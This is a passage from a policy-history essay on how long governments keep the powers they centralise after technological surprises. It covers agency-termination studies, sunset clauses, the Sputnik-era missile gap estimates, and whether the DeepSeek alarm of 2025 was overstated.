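Strong responses most often draw on a plan that already existed. Eisenhower already wanted to strengthen the Secretary of Defense, the EU had a bill before its legislature, and China had rules for synthetic media that it could extend to chatbots. But an existing plan can also call for less control. Britain had decided not to legislate on AI before ChatGPT appeared, and Trump had promised to remove AI rules before DeepSeek released its model. Having a plan is therefore a better guide to what a government will do than to how much authority it will take.

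A pre-existing plan is not essential either. Of all the changes after Sputnik, NASA owed the most to the surprise itself and the least to Eisenhower's earlier plans. Governments also always have more proposals than they adopt. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested treating new models like medicines, which companies must prove safe before they sell them. The idea was familiar and easy to explain, but the administration did not adopt it. People who look back from a successful reform will usually find an earlier proposal for it, so it is easy to overrate the importance of having a plan beforehand.

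A visible rival helps governments fund research more than it helps them oversee it. Japan's computer project helped DARPA get a billion dollars, and competition with the Soviet Union helped almost every part of the American research budget. When domestic companies own the technology, rivalry becomes an argument against restricting them, because any delay might help the other side. This is probably why fear of China has done so little to bring about Aschenbrenner's project. That fear could have a different effect if officials came to believe that the companies' poor security was helping China.

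Whether the legislature is willing to act mostly determines which instruments a government uses. The Democratic Congress of 1958 wanted to act and passed a set of statutes. The European Parliament also wanted to act. In the United States after ChatGPT and Mythos, presidents and their officials used orders, agreements and letters, none of which needed a vote. Anthropic's experience showed that these instruments could still be forceful. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI law was unlikely that year and advised the administration to prepare for the next threat without waiting for legislation.

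Industry opposition explains the difference between the two American responses of 2026 better than the other three conditions do, because the rival, the legislature and the administration's general plans were much the same in June and September. Restricting a single company in June was easier than restricting most of the industry in September. But some company leaders wanted slower development and Trump did not, so the companies were not simply opponents.

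Company resistance also fails sometimes. France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to protect their young AI firms from the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Supporters of those rules had a bill under negotiation and a Parliament that had already voted for the rules. American companies have not had to fight a comparable bill on frontier models, so it is hard to know how much of their success comes from their influence rather than Congress's inaction.

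## How long does centralised authority last?

The American economist Robert Higgs made the best-known argument that governments keep part of what they gain in an emergency. His 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* compares the growth of government to a ratchet. In his account, government grows at its usual pace before a crisis, expands suddenly when it arrives, and shrinks only part of the way afterwards. Normal growth then resumes from a higher level.

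Suppose a government has 100 regulations and adds two a year, so that it would have 110 after five years. A crisis pushes the total to 150, and officials cut it back to 120 by the end of the five years. The ratchet accounts for the ten extra regulations. Nobody can observe the 110, and much of the dispute about Higgs concerns how to estimate it.

Holcombe (1993) examined American federal spending since 1800 in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* Spending seemed to ratchet upwards after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After accounting for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's spending to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression.

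The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that governments need crises to grow. Econlib (2014) quotes his example of Sweden, which avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Cowen also notes that many Western governments were already growing before 1914.

In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, published by the Independent Institute, Higgs replied to tests of his theory based on government spending. He argued that government can also grow in scope and power, which are harder to track with a series of numbers. This is a fair point about oversight, since the letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market cost the Treasury almost nothing, but it also makes his theory harder to disprove.

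Lawyers make a similar argument that constitutional protections shrink in an emergency and never fully recover. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises this argument, along with the idea that panic makes emergency policies excessive. For a ratchet like this to work, some mechanism must let powers grow but stop them from shrinking, and it isn't obvious why legislators who grant a power in fear could not withdraw it once they are calm.

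In the United States, the president can veto attempts by Congress to end emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 at first let Congress end a presidential emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel executive actions without giving the president a chance to veto. *Back to Good* (Weitzman, 2021) explains that a simple majority in both houses is therefore no longer enough to take the powers back. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution.

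### How often agencies end

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the organisations inside the federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 group, about 15 per cent, had disappeared, which is equivalent to losing about 0.3 per cent a year.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He tracked the administrative agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 that appeared in the government's official directory. Of 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. Lewis reported this as 62 per cent, but his counts give 59 per cent, as does The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

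His data cover 6,550 agency-years, where an agency-year is one agency existing for one calendar year. The 251 terminations in that total give a rate of about 3.8 per cent a year, nearly twelve times Kaufman's. If the rate were constant, half of all new agencies would be gone within 18 years and about one in seven would last fifty.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each man chose his agencies. Suppose a department founded ten bureaus in 1930 and closed nine of them by 1960. In 1973, Kaufman would have seen only the survivor. The organisations he found in 1923 had already outlived others founded at the same time, and they all belonged to executive departments, where agencies may be safer. Lewis tracked agencies from their founding, so he included the short-lived ones.

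Lewis also counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions together, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. His rate therefore reflects how often the government dismantles an organisation well, but overstates how often it gives up a task. The rate may also depend on the period, since Lewis accepts that agencies founded before 1946 could have been more durable.

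Neither study covers all the bodies that follow a capability surprise. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the directory, so his sample would exclude President Eisenhower's science committee and Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Such bodies are easier to abolish than the agencies he studied, and probably end sooner.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed peaks about five years after it is founded. They argue that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned how well it works. The American AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and now called CAISI, will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

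That coincidence could matter because agencies are more likely to be terminated after a change of party. In Lewis's 2002 estimates, an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk more than tripled when one party controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Divided government protects agencies, so the 2026 midterm elections also affect the risk.

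### Executive orders and statutes

Presidents can create agencies without Congress, but these agencies have shorter lives on average. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, studied 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Agencies created by statute had lasted an average of 17.6 years, compared with 12.1 years for those created by a department's order and 8.8 years for those created by executive order. The averages count surviving agencies only up to the end of the data, so the true lifetimes are longer.

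Agencies created by statute also tend to be larger, which could protect them. Lewis's 2002 study adjusted roughly for size, and also for whether an agency was meant to be temporary. Agencies created by statute were still about half as likely to end in a given year as other agencies. Kaufman had found no difference, but his data included only 27 terminations.

Agencies created by statute may have lasted longer because Congress legislates mainly for agencies that already have broad support, rather than because of the statute itself. Howell and Lewis also found that agencies created by reorganisation plans, which a president proposed and Congress could block, had lasted 18.6 years on average, slightly longer than the statutory ones. There were only 30 of these, but the result suggests that the consent of Congress may matter more than its form.

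Some agencies created by executive action do last. Howell and Lewis name the NSA as one, and it has existed since 1952. President Kennedy set up the Peace Corps by executive order in 1961, after Republicans in Congress had rejected the idea. By the time Congress considered a law to make the agency permanent, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and abolishing it would have meant a fight with its new supporters.

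### Body, powers, function and independence

A government body, its legal powers, its function and its independence can each survive or lapse separately. Independence here means the freedom to reach and publish conclusions without approval from above. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) observes that this is normal and that the federal government rarely gives up a function it has taken on.

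The table applies the distinction to the main cases. Lifetimes run to December 2026 where an arrangement still exists.

| Arrangement | Lifetime | Body | Legal powers | Function | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's control of military space, 1958 | 19 months | Survives as DARPA | Passed to others | Continues elsewhere | Reduced |
| Pentagon research director, 1958 | 19 years, then a higher rank | Survived as an under secretary | Kept | Continued | Under the defence secretary |
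| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957 | About 15 years | Abolished | None | Revived in 1976 | Ended |
| NASA, 1958 | 68 years so far | Survives | Kept | Continues | Under the president |
| China's chatbot rules, 2023 | Over 3 years so far | Existing regulator | In force | Continues | None |
| Order 14110, 2023 | 448 days | Not applicable | Revoked | Partly continues by agreement | Not applicable |
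| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | 3 years so far | Survives, renamed | None | Continues | Reduced |
| British AI Safety Institute, 2023 | 3 years so far | Survives, renamed and moved | None | Continues | Closer to the prime minister |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models, 2026 | 4 months so far | AI Office survives | In force | Continues | Within the Commission |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | 18 days | Not applicable | Withdrawn, but repeatable | Partly replaced by promises | Not applicable |

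The two AI institutes have lasted more than twice as long as Biden's order, perhaps because they could not compel companies to cooperate. Companies have much more reason to lobby against a reporting requirement than against an office whose tests they can decline. If that is the reason, the bodies that survive a change of government will often be those with the least authority, and counting them will overstate how much oversight remains.

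The two shortest lifetimes are misleading. Order 14110 lasted 448 days but had less effect than that suggests, because officials never finished its reporting system. The controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, but the government kept the power behind them, since the Commerce Department could still reimpose them with another letter. Higgs's point about powers that leave no trace in a budget applies here.

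Independence can disappear without any formal change. CAISSI kept its testing agreements and staff through two changes of name, but it stopped publishing its evaluations. Neither Lewis's method nor Kaufman's would record that as a loss.

### Design choices that affect duration

Lewis's 2004 paper estimates how much legal protections prolong an agency's life. Other things being equal, his results imply that creation by statute adds about 60 per cent to an agency's expected life. Fixed terms for its leaders add about 50 per cent, though the evidence is weak. A requirement to appoint people from both parties roughly triples it, and exemption from the White House's normal review of agency budgets roughly quadruples it. The size of these last two effects is uncertain because the estimates rest on only 23 and 39 agencies, respectively.

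Lewis estimated that an agency with regulatory functions had about a 48 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. A regulator for frontier models might therefore last if Congress created one, but CAISI has no regulatory power and none of the protections that Lewis studied.

Lewis thinks these protections work because they keep an agency's policy close to what the middle member of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close the agency. He had to assume this, because nobody has a good measure of policy across hundreds of agencies. The protections also mean that each president inherits more agencies that he can't easily direct. A protected agency that misjudges a new technology will be harder to correct.

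#### Budgets

An annual budget gives Congress a regular chance to end a programme. Howell and Lewis note that members who dislike an agency created by the president can simply fail to fund it, so the agency is at risk if Congress does nothing, whereas inaction normally protects whatever exists. In practice, Congress funds most agencies because it doesn't have time to fight over every budget line. A budget fixed for several years offers more protection. The British institute has planned funding until 2029/30, but ministers can revise such plans, and they moved the institute to another department despite this funding.

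#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law or power lapses unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the power then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a president used an order to set AI rules at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Congress, which preferred 4, could not override his veto. If his power had instead come from a statute that expired, and the rules fell back to 1, Congress could offer him a new law at 4, and he would sign it because he prefers stricter rules.

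After Sputnik, Congress used a sunset clause to limit the Pentagon's authority over advanced space projects to one year. It passed the law creating NASA before the year ended. The deadline probably helped, but Eisenhower and most of Congress also wanted a decision, which is less common.

The record after later emergencies is mixed. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set several of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the rest until they lapsed in 2020.

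British legislators were stricter with the executive after the London bombings of July 2005. The government wanted to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, describes the proposal's defeat in the House of Commons that November as decisive for the law that followed. Parliament allowed 28 days, subject to annual renewal, and in 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14.

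An expiry date is a weak limit on centralised authority if renewal becomes routine. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 with a time limit and has extended it dozens of times, so President Biden could still use it in 2023 for his AI reporting rules.

#### Mandatory review

A review requires officials to reconsider a power, but the power continues if they do nothing. The National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each emergency, but for more than forty years they neglected to do so. Emergencies also lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but the president is the person who gains from renewal. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative study, finds the same weakness elsewhere and argues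 that constitutions pay too little attention to how an emergency should end.

A review works better if someone other than the holder of the power carries it out, and if the power lapses when nobody does.

### The case for lasting powers and the case for expiring ones

One reason to make centralised powers last is that a dangerous capability remains after the public loses interest. Testing a frontier model requires specialists, secure computers and working relationships with companies, all of which take years to build. Few people with good offers from industry will join an office that may close in eighteen months. Companies also benefit from knowing, when they start training a model, which rules will apply when they finish it.

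Expiry dates favour whoever gains from inaction. A company that dislikes a rule need only persuade a few legislators to delay its renewal, and a deadlocked legislature will let good powers lapse along with bad ones. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, so it probably would not renew one on time.

The case for expiring powers is that governments grant them right after a surprise, when officials have had little time to check the threat and may write rules that soon become obsolete. For example, the computation threshold in Executive Order 14110 could miss a small model with harmful capabilities. An expiry date forces a review of whether the rule still fits. It can also make legislators more willing to grant a strong power.

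People who hold a power also find new uses for it. Trump used emergency powers to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. An official with standing authority to stop a model's release could use it against a company that had annoyed the president. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration when the June 2026 letter arrived.

Most arguments for permanence concern skills and staff, while most arguments for expiry concern the power to compel. A legislature could therefore establish a testing body permanently in law but have its power to stop a release expire every few years unless renewed. Gridlock could still prevent renewal, but legislators could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline that no committee could block.

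Washington has neither protected CAISSI with its own law nor given Order 14409 an expiry date, so the review of frontier models will continue until a president decides to end it. The Commerce Department's claim that it can restrict a model by letter also has no expiry date, and Congress would probably need a president's signature to remove it.

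## How wrong were the estimates behind the missile gap?

Government powers that remain after a surprise are easier to defend if the danger that prompted them was real. For American officials after Sputnik, the main danger was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik with the same type of rocket a few weeks later.

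Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. American strategy relied on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which were kept at a limited number of air bases. Enough missiles, arriving with little warning, could destroy the bombers on the ground and leave the country almost unable to retaliate. The fear was older than Sputnik. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an Air Force report of 30 September 1957 predicted that by 1963 the Soviet Union could aim three missiles at every SAC base and missile site, and might then start a war at very little risk to itself.

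The best-known warning came from a panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither. The panel grew out of a study of civil defence shelters that the National Security Council authorised in April 1957, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and more than ninety people took part. It reported to the council on 7 November, four days after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite. The *Gaither Report* (1957) warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack against which the US Strategic Air Command would be "almost completely vulnerable", and it called the next two years critical. Eisenhower rejected most of the panel's expensive proposals, but a congressional committee that reprinted the report in 1976 ranked it among the most influential documents in modern American strategy.

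### From 500 missiles to four launchers

In December 1957, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). It could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The United States planned to have 24 of its Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

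In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates slightly later. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they expected the first ten missiles in 1959 and judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or, at the latest, 1962.

A footnote to the 1958 estimate explains that the analysts had "selected arbitrarily" the numbers 100 and 500, the two most famous numbers of the missile gap. They wanted some measure of how fast Soviet industry could produce and deploy missiles, and were not predicting how many it would build. A CIA memorandum of February 1959 gives the same explanation and adds that the analysts had no evidence of Soviet intentions.

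It would have been hard not to read the estimates as forecasts. In 1957 the analysts had defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and written that the Soviet Union would seek one as rapidly as possible. The figures in the press were higher still and had no footnotes. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the period, repeats numbers that the columnist Joseph Alsop said he had based on American intelligence. He gave the Soviet Union 500 ICBMs in 1960 and 2,000 in 1963, against 130 American ones.

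For their February 1960 estimate, the analysts switched from counting missiles to counting launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. They also began trying to judge what the Soviet Union was likely to build. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, compares the results with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The table shows successive estimates of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

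| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | – |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The main estimate of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high, although the analysts were looking only about sixteen months ahead. Their estimates for later years were closer because the Soviet Union eventually built a large force. For mid-1963 they expected 350 to 450 launchers and the Air Force expected 640, but the later count was 91.

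By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had much better evidence. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) still put the existing force a little too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the true figure. The agencies had gone from a huge error to a good forecast in about a year.

### The bomber gap

The United States had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. On 13 July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had shown. They estimated the Moscow factory's floor space from German wartime photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts, that production would speed up as the workers gained experience, and that a second factory would follow. In 1956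 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

CIA economists found the error from the bombers' tail numbers. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found tail numbers ending in 0 to 4, such as 20 to 24, but none ending in 5 to 9, and the production dates left no time to build the missing planes. The factory was therefore building batches of five. The Air Force's assumptions about the factory's shifts and efficiency were also wrong.

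After Sputnik, the agencies dropped their large bomber forecasts but still believed that the Soviet Union wanted a force big enough to destroy American targets in a first strike. In Kaplan's interpretation, Air Force analysts simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The agencies' own explanation is that they chose 500 arbitrarily, so in either account the number did not come from evidence about missiles.

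### Guessing from what a rival could build

American analysts had very little evidence, because Soviet secrecy kept Western spies away from the missile programme for most of the 1950s. *NIE 11-12-55* (1955), an earlier estimate of Soviet missiles, acknowledged that it relied partly on America's own experience with missiles and inferred Soviet intentions from what the Soviet military probably needed. Radar and intercepted signals later provided a good deal of information about test flights but almost none about missiles ready for war. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, which was the test range.

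Where evidence was missing, analysts relied on Soviet factory capacity, as the Air Force had done with bombers. The low end of the February 1960 range was based on one plant producing missiles, and the high end on two. But a factory's capacity shows only how many missiles a government could build if it ran the factory at full speed.

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was powerful but very large. Crews could not store its fuel in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw that tests of the SS-6 continued and concluded that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this conclusion the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate, though they add that it rested on the strongest evidence available.

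Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

The best evidence against a large Soviet missile force was the lack of expected signs of one, but it was hard to know how long to wait for them to appear. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the true number must be much higher. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so a country about to deploy 100 of them must have carried out more than six. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few for such a deployment, but the CIA's count was correct and the error was in the forecast of 100 missiles.

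A panel of missile experts came closer to the truth in August 1959. A year earlier it had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then, but there had been only 25, so it concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could still suppose the sites were elsewhere.

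### Who gained from a high number

The Air Force flew the bombers and would operate most of the new missiles, so a large Soviet force was a reason to give it more of the defence budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for that money and consistently gave lower estimates. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Some officers at Strategic Air Command went further than Air Force headquarters and claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

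The Air Force's interests explain at most part of the error. The Army and the Navy had every reason to guess low, but in August 1960 they still expected more than twelve times as many launchers as the Soviet Union had the next summer. Self-interest helps explain why the services' estimates differed, but the lack of evidence and the reliance on factory capacity better explain why all of them were too high.

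Politicians repeated the higher figures. Lanphier had worked for Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president. Symington took Lanphier's claims to Dulles and then, in August 1958, to Eisenhower. That month John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a missile gap, and he repeated the warning during his 1960 presidential campaign.

Kennedy's claim of a missile gap was wrong, but the government's own secret estimates supported it. Even the CIA's August 1960 figure of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 was more than twice the number of Atlas missiles the United States had planned for that year. In February 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House promptly denied that it had reached any such conclusion.

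Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned how many false assumptions lay behind it. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. The flights violated Soviet airspace and he wanted to keep them secret, so he did not tell Symington or the public about the photographs. His calm therefore looked like complacency, as it had after Sputnik.

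Publishing the photographs would probably have helped him less than people often assume. They showed the main test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might put missiles, and Bird and Bird conclude that the photographs could not settle how many missiles it had deployed. Publication would have weakened the wildest claims without ruling out a large force.

Even an improvement in the estimates made people suspicious. In January 1960 a new Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, explained that the agencies now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Lyndon Johnson suspected that the administration had changed the "yardstick" to make the threat look smaller, and he questioned Dulles about it at a bad-tempered Senate hearing. In response, Dulles formed a task force of about thirty CIA analysts.

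New sources ended the argument. In August 1960 the American satellite programme Corona returned its first usable photographs, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. By September analysts had photographs of several launch complexes, most still under construction. They thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be.

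### Inflation or prudence?

Two later works help to distinguish threat inflation from an honest mistake. Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) examines the American government's case for invading Iraq. He looked for claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims across a range of largely unrelated questions, and double standards in how evidence was treated. He also looked for circular arguments, which use a rival's supposed hostility as evidence of its weapons and the weapons as evidence of its hostility. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009) defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Its contributors attribute it to causes including domestic politics, psychology and shared ideas about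 enemies.

The Air Force's position in 1961 looks inflated under Kaufmann's tests. Its intelligence chief dissented from the September estimate and gave four reasons for believing that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One was that the country's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", which is a circular argument of the kind Kaufmann describes. The claims about barns and monasteries were also impossible to disprove, because a failure to find missiles could be taken as evidence that they were well hidden.

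The missile gap fits the rest of Kaufmann's account less well. He blamed the White House, which controlled the secret intelligence and used it to exaggerate the threat, while the press and the opposition failed to act as a check. In the late 1950s the president was sceptical of the threat, and part of the military, the opposition and the press exaggerated it. Secrecy damaged the debate in both cases, but in the missile gap it protected the people who exaggerated.

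A strong objection to all such criticism is that it relies on hindsight. The CIA's own later account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Suppose an analyst in 1960 thought there was a 70 per cent chance of 10 Soviet launchers and a 30 per cent chance of 200. The average, weighted by probability, is 67. If the Soviet Union turned out to have 10, that estimate would look almost seven times too high, even if the analyst had weighed the evidence perfectly. A commander who moved bombers to safer bases because of the 30 per cent chance of 200 launchers would also have acted sensibly.

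An accident and failed tests also delayed the Soviet programme. In October 1960 one of the new missiles exploded at the test range, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and more tests failed in early 1961. American analysts could not have foreseen these delays, which probably kept the force smaller than Soviet leaders had planned.

This defence works for some of the estimates but not all. Preparing for a dangerous possibility is prudent, but it doesn't make the possibility likely. In August 1960 Dulles chose the middle programme, with 400 launchers by mid-1963, as the closest approximation to what the Soviet Union was actually doing, so it was his best guess and not a worst case. The February 1960 estimate gave a range to express uncertainty, and the true figure was far below it. A reasonable range can still miss, but analysts who had not found a single operational launch site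 should have allowed for the possibility that there were hardly any.

The CIA's estimates look mostly like an honest error made with too much confidence. The Air Force's figures look more like exaggeration, especially those it gave after the satellite photographs arrived. Alsop's numbers and Symington's claims always went beyond the evidence, although both men may have believed them.

### The bomb that came early

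American analysts could also be too optimistic. In July 1949 they judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast on 20 September, after American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the test. Analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain and how much time it had saved by spying on the American project.

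They greatly overestimated the number of SS-6 missiles but underestimated the missile's power. In 1957, they calculated from the weight of the second Sputnik that the rocket could carry a warhead of about 2,000 pounds to the United States. The warhead actually weighed about 6,000 pounds.

American intelligence did much better on Sputnik. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that it had expected a Soviet satellite to reach orbit by the end of 1957. But the launch was a single event that the Soviets had announced in advance. To forecast the size of a missile force, analysts had to predict years of Soviet leaders' secret decisions, some of which they had not yet made.

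Each mistake may have encouraged the opposite one. An official who had predicted the Soviet bomb four years too late had good reason to fear being late about the missile. After the missile gap, analysts seem to have become too cautious. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had done much in the 1950s to spread the fear that SAC was vulnerable, argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts during the 1960s had usually underestimated future Soviet missile forces. A few episodes cannot establish a rule, but they show that American estimates of Soviet weapons were not always inflated.

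### What rested on the inflated figures

After 1957 the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The Air Force also spread its bombers over more bases and planned to keep some of them in the air. The need for these precautions depended less on the exact number of Soviet missiles, because even a small force could threaten bombers parked close together.

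The figures also affected analysts who thought they were being careful. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, tested their plans against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but even these lower numbers were above the Army and Navy's forecast for 1961. From 1959 the researchers received estimates only from the Air Force and SAC, and most of them did not know that other agencies expected far fewer missiles.

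The dispute did serious diplomatic damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter write that the missile gap controversy led directly to this failure.

Kennedy's missile build-up is the largest decision that people attribute to the inflated estimates. In March 1961, when the official figures were still far too high, he asked Congress for more missile submarines and the capacity to build the Minuteman, a new ICBM, much faster. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union planned. He had approved the arsenal, so he had a motive to blame the intelligence.

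His explanation is more convincing for early 1961 than for the years that followed, because the false figures helped to start the build-up but cannot explain its final size. The September estimate arrived only six months after Kennedy's request, yet the build-up continued. McNamara did not settle on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles until late 1964, more than three years after he had learned that the Soviet lead did not exist. By then the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more missiles, and he probably could not have won approval for many fewer.

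The mistake also shifted some authority within the government. In the early 1950s the armed services were almost solely responsible for assessing foreign military forces, and the CIA was supposed to stick mainly to economics and science. After the CIA's analysts helped correct the bomber gap and the missile gap, new directives gave the agency a wider role in military intelligence. This centralisation made threat inflation harder because it reduced the influence of the service that had most to gain from a high estimate.

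NASA had much less to do with the missile estimates. Eisenhower signed the law creating it in July 1958, around the time Symington first asked Dulles about Soviet missile tests and before the missile gap became a major issue in elections. The case for a civilian space agency rested on the Soviet satellites, which were real and heavier than anything the United States had launched. The law left weapons to the Pentagon, so NASA could not have closed a missile gap.

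The two alarms were partly connected, because fear of a missile attack made Congress more willing to act on anything to do with space. But if Eisenhower had been able to prove in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have only four launchers in 1961, the Air Force and Kennedy would have lost an argument for more missiles, while the Democrats who wanted a space agency could still have pointed to two Soviet satellites.

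## Were the alarms over DeepSeek and Mythos overstated?

American analysts needed spy satellites to discover that there was no missile gap. DeepSeek's claims were much easier to check, because anyone could download its models and test them. Claims about Mythos were harder to check, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners and government testers, and everyone else had to rely on their reports.

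### How close was DeepSeek?

DeepSeek caused alarm in January 2025 because people believed that its R1 model equalled the best American ones and that the company had built it for very little money. Both beliefs came up at a House subcommittee hearing that April. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, testified that R1 competed well with the leading American models at a lower cost. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called it "on par" with some of the most advanced American systems, though she thought China as a whole was still months behind.

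In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, gave the same hearing a lower estimate. He put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models. He compared V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about the same on standard tests and had reportedly finished training eight months earlier.

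This comparison probably makes DeepSeek look slower than it was, because the alarm was mostly about R1. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the model R1 came close to matching. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI had told American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek was still behind by all these figures, but a four-month lead is much less comfortable than an eight-month one.

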